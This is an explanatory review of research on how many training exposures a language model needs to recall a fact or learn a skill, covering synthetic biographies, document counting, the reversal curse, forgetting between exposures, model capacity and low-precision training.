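# How Many Training Documents a Language Model Needs to Learn a Specific Skill

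## What counts as an exposure and what counts as having a skill

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to everything that might come next in a text. Its predictions depend on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Small research models have about ten million parameters, and commercial models have many billions. Developers train a model on a corpus, a collection of web pages, books, articles and program code that can run to trillions of words. Only a handful of those documents may mention a small town's founding date, and perhaps a few hundred explain some laboratory technique. The minimum number a model needs to learn the date or the technique matters equally to people who want models to know rare things and to people who remove documents from a corpus so that a model does not learn something dangerous.

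The model processes text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. A document is a single item of the corpus, such as a web page or a program file, and can be any length. Training goes through the documents in batches. For each batch, the software calculates the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions were from the tokens that actually followed. The loss for one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so it is zero at a probability of 100% and about 4.6 at 1%. The software averages this over the batch and then completes one gradient step by making a small change to each parameter, calculated to lower the loss. An epoch is a full pass through a dataset.

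Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset that the developers choose for a purpose, such as a few thousand questions with good answers.

An exposure occurs each time a training step includes text that states a given fact or shows a given skill. Training on a document for three epochs gives three exposures, so the number of exposures equals the number of documents only when training makes a single pass.

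### Three ways to count

Suppose that 500 documents in a corpus of 10¹² tokens explain how to repair one kind of clock, and that each is 1,000 tokens long. They make up 500 × 1,000 ÷ 10¹² = 5 × 10⁻⁷ of the corpus, or 0.00005%. With batches of 4 million tokens, a single pass takes 250,000 gradient steps, so if the documents come in random order, one arrives about every 500 steps on average. If the corpus grows tenfold without any new clock-repair documents, the number stays at 500, but the share falls to 0.000005% and the average spacing grows to about 5,000 steps.

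Whether the number of exposures, their share of the corpus or the interval between them matters most depends on how the model learns. If each exposure has a lasting effect and the effects add up, the number should matter most. If the model has limited capacity and parts of the corpus compete for it, the share should matter most. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) take this second view in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* and describe their experiments by the mixing ratio, the share of training tokens that comes from one dataset. If the effect of an exposure fades, the next one has to come before it is lost. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, proposed a "learnability threshold", an interval between exposures beyond which a model never acquires a fact, however long it trains. Experiments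 support more than one of these accounts, and for some behaviours the number and the share lead to opposite conclusions.

### Synthetic biographies

To control such quantities, researchers write the documents themselves. The standard document is a synthetic biography, a short text about an invented person. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, built the set that others have copied. Their program invented 100,000 people with unique names and randomly chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. The employer determined a sixth attribute, the city of work. The program then wrote one sentence per attribute, picking the wording from about 50 templates, so one version might say a person "was born on" a date and another that the person "came into this world" on it.

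*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) gives the reasons for adapting this design. No fact follows from another, so a right answer has to come from memory rather than reasoning. The city of work in the original set is not fully independent of the other facts, but Gu and colleagues use only five attributes, all independent. The experimenter decides how often each fact appears, and the text still reads like ordinary English. Scoring is also simple, since Gu and colleagues only have to give the model the words "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" and check whether it continues with exactly the right city.

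*What the Loss Curve Misses* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) shows how precisely exposures can be controlled. The study divided invented people into nine equal groups and showed each group to the model a different number of times, doubling from 1 to 256, counting one biography as one exposure. In one set of runs, biographies of 20,000 people were scattered through web text to make a corpus of a billion tokens. The biographies took up 72 million of these tokens, or about 63 each. A person shown eight times accounts for about 500 tokens in a billion, the same share that the clock documents have of their corpus.

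| | Exposures | Share of tokens | Steps between exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock documents in 10¹² tokens | 500 | 0.00005% | 500 |
| Clock documents in 10¹³ tokens | 500 | 0.000005% | 5,000 |
| One person seen eight times by Lu and Zhang's model | 8 | 0.00005% | about 3,800 |

In those runs the model rarely learned facts that it had seen eight times or fewer. This doesn't establish that a model will also miss the clock documents. The share is the same, but there are about sixty times as many exposures, and Lu and Zhang's model, at about 40 million parameters, is tiny by current standards.

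Every fact in the biographies is arbitrary, so nothing else in the corpus can help the model learn it. This is their main strength, but it also limits what they can show about skills like clock repair, which a model can learn partly from pages on watches, gears and springs.

### Why natural text is hard to count

Exposures are harder to count in real documents. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, call it very difficult to quantify how often a fact occurs in training. For example, one page might say that a town dates from 1871, another that it celebrated its 150th anniversary in 2021, and a third might name the founder but no year. Whether these count as one, two or three exposures depends on how an exposure is defined.

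Even counting exact copies requires a rule for how much text must match. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* points out that developers use different rules to check whether a test question was in the training data. According to their reports, OpenAI looked for a shared string of 50 characters for GPT-4, and Meta looked for a shared run of eight tokens for Llama 3.

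Such rules miss near-copies, which still have an effect. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) planted made-up 100-token passages and altered versions of them in the training data, then measured how easily someone could tell from the model's probabilities that it had trained on a passage. A version with ten tokens replaced had about 0.60 to 0.65 times the effect of an exact copy, and a version with half the tokens replaced had 0.13 to 0.19 times the effect. They also searched a web corpus whose makers had already removed duplicate documents. A passage with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 near-copies that differed in about a tenth of their tokens, and more than 20,000 looser ones. If these effects add up, the 3,000 near-copies alone have the same effect as about 1,800 exact copies, and a count of exact copies misses well over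 half of the total.

Documents can also share content but hardly any wording. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, which is public, for items that pose the same task as a question in a standard test. They covered 1% of the pretraining text and all of the later training data. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one match, as did 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. No single standard text-matching method removed more than 6.5% of the matches. Any error in the search would be a missed match, so the true number is probably higher. For the same reason, most published counts of how often something appears in a model's natural training text are undercounts.

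### Reciting, recalling and applying

From the same documents, a model may learn to recite a passage, to state a fact in words it has not seen, or to apply a skill to new cases. Chang and colleagues based a set of tests on this distinction, using invented texts such as an account of a government of Mars. One probe repeats a sentence from the text without its last words, another does the same with a paraphrase, and a third requires combining several sentences to supply the ending. After each exposure, the probability of the right ending rose most for the repeated sentence and least for the combination.

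Researchers usually test recitation by giving the model the beginning of a training passage and checking whether it produces the rest word for word. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) grouped passages by how often they occurred, from 2 to 900 times, and found that the fraction a model could recite rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies. Models seldom recited passages with only a few copies, though it did happen.

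Repeating the same document helps much less with knowledge of a fact. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on a single fixed biography per person, going through the set 540 times. Given the preceding text of a biography, the model predicted the first token of each attribute with more than 99% accuracy. But after fine-tuning on questions and answers about half of the people, it answered 9.7% of questions about the other half correctly. A model trained on five biographies per person, with different wording and sentence order, got 96.6% right.

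To explain this, they trained simple classifiers to read a person's employer from the model's internal state at various points in the biography. With one fixed biography per person, a classifier applied just after the name was right about 2% of the time, and classifiers succeeded only just before the employer appeared. The model had tied the employer to the preceding sentences and hardly at all to the person. With five varied biographies, classifiers could read the employer almost perfectly near the start, before any attribute had appeared. So five hundred identical pages and five hundred differently worded ones are the same number of exposures to a fact, but they can leave the model in quite different states.

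Kirchenbauer and colleagues found something similar with invented news events. Models trained on bare lists of the facts soon memorized the lists almost completely, but improved least on multiple-choice questions about them. Models trained on articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries improved more. However, there were far fewer lists than other documents, so training repeated them faster, and the experiment does not separate the effect of faster repetition from the effect of style.

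A skill is even harder to tie to a number of documents, because no single document contains it. Gu and colleagues taught small models to calculate the slope of a line between two points with whole-number coordinates from 0 to 99, and tested them on 1,000 newly sampled questions. About 99 million such questions exist, too many for a small model to memorize. The training examples have to show the method often enough, and with enough different numbers, for the model to learn it.

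Testing a skill on new cases also requires deciding how much those cases must differ from the training examples. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in a test of reasoning puzzles, and its score rose by about 20 percentage points on the other half as well. Its score on a related set of detective puzzles did not change, though that set is a weak control because the model was close to guessing on it from the start. Still, across their tests the gains were mostly limited to the benchmark used for training, and whether that counts as learning a skill depends on how broadly the skill is defined.

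### Three tests of having a skill

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) notes that a score depends on the prompt, the model and its background knowledge together. The simplest test, called zero-shot, is to state the task without any examples and see whether the model shows the skill. A few-shot prompt adds some worked examples without changing the model's parameters. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) quotes a finding from the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, that zero-shot scores improve steadily with model size but few-shot scores improve faster. The choice between the two can therefore matter a good deal for a large model.

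The remaining test is light fine-tuning, which means training the model briefly on examples of the skill and testing it again. This can reveal abilities that no prompt brings out, but, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes, it can also teach new ones. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment avoids this problem by fine-tuning on questions about only half of the people, which can teach the model how to answer questions but contain no information about the other half.

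Each test also needs a passing score. In Lu and Zhang's web-text runs, recall rose from 20% to 80% between roughly 10 and 100 exposures, so setting the passing score at 80% instead of 20% would raise the reported requirement about tenfold.

The gap between tests can be wider than that. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained a model on molecules written as strings of characters, in which a digit marks the place where a ring of atoms closes. They left those digits in the text but excluded them from the loss, so that the model never practised predicting them. Where a ring should close, it gave the right digit a probability of 0.0004. Anyone who tested it at that point would have said that it lacked the skill. Two gradient steps after the digits returned to the loss, the probability was 0.36. (A step averages over many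 examples, so two steps are not two documents.)

Marosi and Antal did the same in chess with replies to check, the moves a player must make when their king is attacked. The model with no training on these replies put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check, against 2% for a normally trained model. But in positions with more than one legal reply, its top-ranked legal reply matched the human player's move 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the normally trained model and 30% by chance. Judged by how it ranks legal replies, the model needed almost no training on answering check, because the rest of the games had taught it nearly everything, but it still had a good deal to learn about playing legal moves.

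## How often a fact must appear before a model can recall it

The most direct way to find out how many documents a fact needs is to ask a trained model questions and count the training documents relevant to each one. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues did this with models of up to 176 billion parameters in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023). They studied long-tail knowledge, which consists of facts that appear in very few training documents.

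### Counting the documents behind a question

To search hundreds of gigabytes of text, Kandpal and colleagues used a program that finds the names of people, places and things in each document and links them to database entries, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" count as the same person. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. To check the method, they read one counted document for each of 300 questions. A third of these documents contained enough to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and 40% didn't help. If the sample is typical, a question with 100 counted documents has about 33 that give the answer.

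Accuracy rose steadily with the number of counted documents. BLOOM-176B, the largest model, answered about 25% of trivia questions with around ten counted documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase. The curve averages over many questions, so it doesn't show a point at which a fact goes from unknown to known.

People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, and so did language models that had the right paragraph in their prompt, so these questions aren't harder to understand than common ones. The answers to common questions might still be easier to guess.

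To test whether the documents cause recall, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on web text. They took 100 trivia questions from each range of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted every document counted for those questions and trained a second model on what remained. The second model did much worse on questions that had many documents before the deletion. Both models did badly on questions that had only a few. The deletions would have made little difference if the correlation had come only from guessing, so the documents do cause recall.

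However, the experiment removes all of a question's documents at once, so it can't show how many the model needed. The deletions also changed more than the number of relevant documents. They removed about 30% of the corpus, which shortened training by the same amount, and deleting every page that mentions both Dante and Florence also removes much other information about Dante.

### The same pattern during training and across languages

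In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how OLMo-7B learned 1,197 facts, such as the capital of France, in 12 languages. They used the model's published training corpus and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. For each fact, they counted the documents that contain both the subject and the answer. They then measured the correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of a right answer, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. The correlation was weak after 10,000 gradient steps, 0.95 after 30,000, and 0.93 after 400,000, or about 1.7 trillion tokens.

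Frequency predicts much less reliably whether a model will recall any single fact. For each language, Liu and colleagues looked for the document count that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't. In English the best cut-off was 108 documents, which classified 82% of the facts correctly. But the model answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been nearly as accurate. The result therefore doesn't show that an English fact needs 108 documents.

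The cut-offs for other languages ranged from 12 documents in Spanish to 3,485 in Arabic, but an Arabic fact is unlikely to need 290 times as many documents as a Spanish one. The counts are unreliable partly because they mix languages in which a pair such as "France" and "Paris" has the same spelling. Knowledge also carries over between languages. The model recalled 209 Arabic facts that fell below the Arabic cut-off, and Liu and colleagues attribute most such cases to transfer from English. As evidence, they found that the model's internal states were closer to those for the English version when it recalled a rare fact than when it missed one. However, many of the recalled facts involved continents or religions, which have few possible answers, so some may have been guesses.

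Accuracy in English reached about 80% after 50,000 steps and barely rose afterwards, although the number of exposures to each fact must have grown about eightfold by step 400,000. Perhaps most of the English facts were so common that the model had learned them by step 50,000. But we would also expect this plateau if a fact's share of the corpus matters more than the number of exposures, because longer training increases the number and leaves the share unchanged. Comparing common and rare facts in the same corpus can't separate the effect of share from the effect of number.

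### A formula for model size and frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined frequency and model size in one formula. They asked 16 models from four families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated service checked whether each reference existed and had the right details, and another model judged whether it fitted the topic. The resulting score *q* runs from 0 to 1, and the fitted formula is

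ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = 1.48 log₁₀*P* + 0.46 log₁₀*S* − 5.19

Here *P* is the number of parameters in billions and *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic in OpenAlex, a public catalogue. The left side is the log odds of the score. The score *q* itself follows an S-shaped curve, which is flat for small models on rare topics, rises in the middle and flattens again near 1.

For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula predicts a score of 0.57 on a topic with a million works and 0.25 on one with a thousand. It also predicts that a model with ten times as many parameters would score the same on a topic about 1,650 times rarer (10 to the power of 1.48/0.46).

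The formula accounts for 60% of the variance in scores across the 384 combinations of model and topic, while model size alone accounts for 42%. It fits better within single families, where it accounts for 74% to 94%, but each family has only three to six models. Scores for models of the same size but with different training differed by up to 0.23, which neither variable can explain. The formula also fails for the smallest models, which produce templates instead of references. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were the same book with different years. Smith co-founded the service that checked the references, but the other four authors compared the results with human judgments.

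The main difficulty here is that *S* does not measure exposures to a fact. A topic with a million works has more papers to know about, but not necessarily more text about each one. The models could also choose which references to list, so on a large topic they could pick famous ones. Citation counts are a closer proxy for how often a single fact appears. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B version. This suggests that a larger model can learn a reference from fewer mentions.

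More recent models can recall a great deal about obscure subjects, but their recall is often incomplete. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,094 questions about facts on which sources disagree, using web pages that a standard quality filter would discard. For example, one page gives Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and another as 27 August. The three strongest of 32 models gave at least one documented answer on 97% to 98% of the questions, but gave both on only about half. Models gave both answers more often when more documents supported the less common one.

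I would not conclude from the low failure rate that these models can recall nearly any rare fact, because Mother Teresa's birthday is not rare on the web as a whole, and Pan and colleagues kept only answers they could confirm from authoritative sources elsewhere. They counted documents in a public corpus because most developers don't disclose their own. Kandpal and colleagues' data give some support for this substitution. When they ranked trivia questions by document count in five corpora, the rankings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 with each other. A public corpus is therefore a reasonable guide to which facts are rarer, but not to how many times a particular model saw them.

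### How many facts fit in a model

When a model fails to recall a rare fact, the fact may have appeared too rarely in training, or the model may have had no capacity left to store it. A model's capacity is the amount of information, in bits, that its parameters can store. Allen-Zhu and Li measured it using the synthetic biographies from their earlier experiments. Specifying one of *n* equally likely options takes log₂*n* bits. A birth date in the biographies is one of 67,200 possible dates, so it carries 16.0 bits, while a birth city is one of 200 and carries 7.6. Adding the university, field of study, employer and pronoun brings the total to 47.6 bits per person.

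A model may also know a fact only partly, giving the right city a probability of, say, 30%. To allow for this, Allen-Zhu and Li add up the model's loss on the tokens that state a person's attributes, ignoring the filler around them. If that total is *L*, the model has stored

47.6 − *L* / ln 2

bits about the person. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all the options has stored nothing, and one that is certain of every right answer has stored all 47.6 bits. They add a similar term for people's names, sum over everyone in the dataset and divide by the number of parameters.

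After 1,000 exposures to each person, models of many shapes and sizes up to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. A model with 500 million parameters can therefore store about a billion bits after 1,000 exposures. At 47.6 bits per person, that is enough for 21 million people, or about 105 million facts at five per person. The true figure is slightly lower because the names also take up space. After 100 exposures, the same model can store about half as many facts, or roughly 52 million.

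This doesn't mean that a fact needs 100 exposures, let alone 1,000. The measurements come from models given more to learn than they could hold. Models with a little spare capacity learned almost everything after 1,000 exposures, and the main experiments did not test fewer than 100. The training text also consisted entirely of biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave seven eighths of the tokens to other people, most of whom appeared no more than once, capacity for the original group at 100 exposures fell about twentyfold. Gu and colleagues found a sharp threshold in mixed data, below which models learned almost none of the biographies.

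In *Octen-WebGR*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested much lower counts on real data. They trained models to name the web page people want when they type a search query, so each query-page pair is a small fact to memorize. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters and an index of 32 million pages, going from 2 to 16 exposures per pair raised storage from 0.19 to 0.69 bits per parameter. After 16 exposures, the model ranked the right page first for 67% of its training queries. Storage was still well below 2 bits per parameter, so recall was probably limited more by too few exposures than by lack of capacity.

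A model with 4 billion parameters ranked the right page first for 37% of the query-page pairs it had seen only once. The success rate depended heavily on the page. In another run, a single exposure was enough 44% of the time for pages in the older part of the index and 10% of the time for newly added ones. The older pages typically had 98 different queries leading to them, while the new ones had two. The model was often connecting a new query to a page it had already learned, which is easier than learning an arbitrary fact about an unfamiliar person.

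### Why wording changes the number

More repetition doesn't make up for a lack of variety. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a larger model, with 682 million parameters, for 1,350 passes over one fixed biography per person, and it still could not answer questions about the people. The main exception was the birth date, which always came right after the name. The standard model got it right 33% of the time. Models trained on fixed biographies still store the information, since they hold nearly as many bits per parameter as those trained on varied ones.

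Allen-Zhu and Li also separated the effect of new wording from that of sentence order, keeping the model and the training settings the same:

| Training text for each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One biography in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings in the same order | 41% |
| One wording in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings in random order | 96.6% |

Shuffling the sentences alone helped more than rewording them alone, probably because shuffling makes the preceding sentence an unreliable clue, while the name is always there.

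Other changes to the training data have the same benefit. Adding French translations raised accuracy to about 40%. Mixing questions about half of the people into pretraining, instead of leaving them for fine-tuning, raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, even with only one biography per person. Varied biographies of some people also improved answers about others who had only one. In a natural corpus, the many pages about celebrities may therefore reduce the number of pages a model needs about everyone else.

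Xu and colleagues compared varied queries with repeated ones, keeping the number of exposures fixed. They gave each of 3.8 million pages 16 training examples, either two queries repeated eight times each or 16 different queries. Accuracy on queries the model had never seen was 12.0% before this training, 18.6% after the repeated queries and 30.6% after the varied ones, so the varied queries raised accuracy nearly three times as much. In the experiment with 32 million pages, raising the exposures per pair from 2 to 16 lowered accuracy on unseen queries from 17.9% to 14.5%, even though accuracy on the trained queries kept rising.

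### Facts learned in one direction only

Paraphrases that all present a fact in one direction don't teach a model to recall it in the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as Uriah Hawthorne being the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, each worded 30 ways. When the description always came before the name, the model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name always came first, it could supply the description 50.0% of the time and the name 0.0% of the time, and it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Models can easily reverse a statement that appears in the prompt, so the failure lies in what training stores.

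Next-token prediction may explain why models fail to recall facts in reverse. Training on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A, but it never requires the model to produce A from B. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested this in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* by changing the training task. Ordinary fine-tuning gave close to 0% accuracy on reversed questions, even though the training data showed many other facts in both directions. They then put a copy of each sentence, with some words blanked out, before the full sentence, so that the model sometimes had to work out A from B. This raised accuracy to 45% for facts about invented celebrities and 17% for comparisons between nonsense words. When they never blanked out A, accuracy returned to zero. In the model's internal states, a fact and its reverse looked no more related than two unrelated facts, so the model seems to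 have stored the reverse as a separate fact.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap in real knowledge. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. They suspect that web pages usually mention the celebrity first, although they couldn't check GPT-4's training data. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that the problem remains even with trillions of training tokens. Most facts are rare, so many will appear in only one direction however large the corpus is. They propose training on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping the words in each name in their original order.

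Exposures to a fact should be counted separately for each direction. If 480 of 500 documents name the celebrity first and 20 name the parent first, a model has 480 exposures for the question "Who is the celebrity's parent?" and 20 for "Who is the parent's child?" Kandpal and colleagues' method would count 500 for both.

### From ten exposures to a thousand

The controlled experiments suggest that a model needs roughly ten to a few hundred exposures to recall an arbitrary fact, provided the wording varies and the fact is stated in the same direction as the question. Lu and Zhang's small model rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer in training. After 100 exposures per fact, a model still stores well below its full capacity, and a model near capacity may need around 1,000. One exposure is sometimes enough when the model has already learned a lot about the subject. The experiments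 found no sufficient number of exposures when every exposure used the same wording or stated the fact in the reverse direction.

In natural text, recall improves over a wider range, from about 10 to 10,000 documents. I think much of this spread comes from averaging. Each group of questions mixes facts that appear in many different wordings with facts that appear in copies of one page, and accurate document counts with inaccurate ones.

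These counts can overstate or understate how many documents a model needs. They overstate it when they include near-identical copies, documents that give the fact in the wrong direction, or documents that never state the fact. About two thirds of the documents that Kandpal and colleagues sampled did not state it fully. The counts understate the requirement when the method misses documents, for example because they refer to Dante only as "the poet" or are in another language.

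The number of exposures a model needs also looks too low when the model can guess the answer or infer it from something else. Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions with no counted documents because they thought the counting program had probably made a mistake, so their curve doesn't show how often a model would be right with no exposures at all. But in their second training run, they deleted every counted document for the rarest questions, and this made little difference to the model's already low accuracy. At least some of its correct answers on those questions therefore probably came from guesses or from documents that the count had missed.

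## What a single exposure changes and how it is forgotten

Counting exposures to a fact after training shows their combined effect, but not how much each one added or how long its effect lasted. To measure this, Chang and colleagues resumed pretraining from several OLMo checkpoints. Every 100 steps, they replaced part of a batch with some of their invented articles, such as the one about a government of Mars. The model trained on 40 of these articles ten times in the same wording, on another 40 ten times in different wordings, and on 40 more only once. Ordinary pretraining then continued for 1,500 more steps.

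### The jump and the decay

When a batch contained an article, the log probability of the right answers about it rose immediately and kept rising for several more steps. The rise continued because the optimizer, the algorithm that decides how far to move each parameter, averages the current gradient with those of recent steps. The gradient gives the direction and strength of each parameter's effect on the loss. Averaging lets a batch influence later updates, though after 50 steps less than 1% of its weight in the average remains. Chang and colleagues took the highest log probability within 50 steps as the full immediate gain. After that peak, the log probability fell until the next exposure raised it again.

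The model with 7 billion parameters gained more from an exposure than the one with 1 billion. The amount of earlier training made no clear difference. A checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than one trained on 170 billion.

The decay was fast at first and then slowed. If *R* is the fraction of the gain that remains *t* steps after the peak, then between two times *t*₁ and *t*₂ it changes by about

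−*a* log₁₀(*t*₂ / *t*₁)

For the 7-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, *a* was about 0.25 for articles in identical wording. The model therefore lost about a quarter of the original gain between step 100 and step 1,000 after the peak, and would take until step 10,000 to lose another quarter. For reworded articles *a* was 0.21, so the model forgot them slightly more slowly.

Identical copies also produced larger immediate gains, even on questions that paraphrased the article. But about 1,000 steps after the last insertion, faster forgetting had cancelled most of this advantage.

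With real documents, a single exposure has a very small effect. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 2 1B during mid-training, a shorter stage after pretraining in which the learning rate (the overall size of the steps) falls to zero. They made 7,814 pairs of similar documents, mostly scientific papers, encyclopedia pages and forum posts, and randomly chose one from each pair to insert into the training data. They repeated the official training run of 50 billion tokens with these insertions and compared the result with the original model, which had trained on the same data in the same order apart from the replaced text.

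One exposure to a new document raised the log probability of its text by an average of 0.022 per token, which makes each token about 2% more likely. Scientific papers that neither model had trained on also gained 0.042 per token, because the inserted papers taught the model about scientific papers in general. A paper's own exposure added 0.023, less than the gain from training on the other papers. The effect varied a great deal between documents. Even by comparing the two models directly, Banaei and colleagues could identify only 4% to 9% of the inserted documents at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the others.

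For papers that the model saw up to 32 times, the effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of exposures. The effect also faded, and documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the 23,852 steps kept at most 21% of their measured peak by the end of training. However, early and late documents had similar effects by then, because the early ones were inserted when the learning rate was higher and had produced larger initial gains.

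### The learnability threshold

If the decay continues along the same line, the gain from an exposure eventually reaches zero. Chang and colleagues calculated that this would take about 100 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps, for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, though their estimates ranged from about 70 billion to over a trillion tokens depending on the test and the checkpoint. They call this interval the learnability threshold. If exposures to a fact are further apart than this, the model loses each gain before the next exposure. In a corpus of 10¹³ tokens, a fact would have to appear about 100 times to stay within the threshold.

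Batch size changes the threshold much more when it is measured in tokens than in training steps. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, the threshold fell from about 100 billion tokens to about 3 billion, and they concluded that large batches help a model retain facts. But the smaller batch takes 16 times as many steps to cover the same amount of text, and the threshold in steps only fell from about 25,000 to about 11,000. Forgetting therefore seems to depend more on how many updates the model has gone through than on how much text it has processed.

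The decay also limits how much a model can accumulate when exposures are closer together. Suppose that a fact appears once every 500 steps, as the clock documents do in the corpus of 10¹² tokens, and that each gain fades along the line described above. After 25,000 steps, old gains disappear as fast as new ones arrive. If the gains add up, their total just before each new exposure then stays at about five times the gain from a single exposure. In the corpus of 10¹³ tokens, where the interval is 5,000 steps, it stays at about a third of a single gain. The total is therefore about fifteen times larger in the smaller corpus, although both corpora contain 500 documents about the fact. This balance between gains and losses would also explain why OLMo-7B's accuracy on English facts barely rose after 50,000 steps in the study by Liu and colleagues.

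*Learning Under Forgetting* (2026) finds the same outcome in a simulation of 10,000 separate memories. Each memory grows stronger when its item comes up, and all of them shrink by 1.5% every 32 updates. Some items come up far more often than others. At first, training establishes rarer and rarer items, but in the long run the steady losses limit how rare an item can be and still persist. Because the simulation assumes this forgetting, it can't show that language models forget in the same way.

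Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence with *Hubble*, a set of models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters built to study memorization. They inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions into one corpus of 100 billion tokens and another of 500 billion. On nearly every test, a given number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus. In another experiment, a model that received the insertions only in the first quarter of training had not memorized them by the end of training, while one that received them only in the last quarter had memorized more than a model that received them throughout.

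These results show that the interval between exposures matters, but not that there is a threshold beyond which nothing accumulates. Chang and colleagues followed the decay for only about 1,500 steps after the last insertion, and the threshold lies about 17 times further out. If the decay levels off before then, a little of each gain will last, and enough exposures could add up at any interval. The early documents in mid-training may have kept up to 21% of their gain after some 20,000 steps, but they don't settle the question because the falling learning rate would have slowed forgetting. The proportional growth up to 32 copies doesn't settle it either, because doubling the number of copies in a run of fixed length also halves the interval between them.

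### From small gains to recall

Each exposure raises the probability of the right answer a little, but the model gives that answer only once it is the most probable. In Lu and Zhang's simple account of this, each exposure makes a certain amount of progress towards a fact, and the model recalls the fact when the total passes a threshold. The number of exposures needed is the threshold divided by the progress per exposure. This account leaves out forgetting, but it shows how the optimizer affects the number of exposures needed.

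Most language models train with an optimizer called Adam. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average *v* of the squared gradient and divides every update by √*v*, which keeps step sizes similar across parameters. But when a parameter's gradients are large for reasons unrelated to a fact, the division also shrinks the part of the update that teaches the fact.

Now suppose that something adds random noise to the gradient, with an average squared size of *s*². The noise points in no particular direction, so it doesn't push the model away from the fact on average. But Adam now divides by √(*v* + *s*²), and each exposure makes less progress. If *g* is the gradient that the fact itself contributes for one parameter, an exposure moves that parameter by an amount proportional to *g*/√*v*, which lowers the loss on the fact in proportion to *g*²/√*v*. Adding this up over all parameters with and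 without the noise gives the exposure multiplier, the factor by which the required number of exposures rises:

*m* = Σ (*g*² / √*v*) ÷ Σ (*g*² / √(*v* + *s*²))

If the noise is proportional to the existing gradient for every parameter, so that *s*² = *rv*, everything else cancels and

*m* = √(1 + *r*)

When the noise is as large as the gradient (*r* = 1), each exposure counts for 0.71 of a normal one, so the model needs 1.41 times as many exposures.

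Lu and Zhang wanted to know what this means for low-precision training, in which the chips multiply numbers with 4 bits each instead of the usual 16. This saves time and energy, but the rounding adds errors to the gradient. They trained small models both ways on synthetic biographies, either alone or mixed into web text:

| | Biographies only | Biographies in web text |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in loss with 4-bit training | 0.5% | 2% |
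| Exposures needed, relative to 16-bit training | 1.32 times | 1.52 times |
| The same, with both models tested in 16-bit | 1.26 times | 1.30 times |
| The same, compared at equal loss | 1.25 times | 1.22 times |

In web text, recall climbs between about 10 and 100 exposures, and 4-bit training shifts this whole range to higher exposure counts. A fact that needs 50 exposures in 16-bit training would need about 76 in 4-bit training. Some of this difference comes from rounding errors during the test, as the third row shows, but much of it remains without them.

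The average loss barely reflects the difference because common facts dominate it. In the biography-only corpus, half of the tokens that state a fact belong to people who appeared 256 times in training, and both models predict those tokens well. For people who appeared one to four times, the loss on fact tokens was 0.67 to 0.85 higher with 4-bit training. For people who appeared at least 32 times, it was at most 0.07 higher. A developer who compares only the average loss could conclude that the two models had learned the same things.

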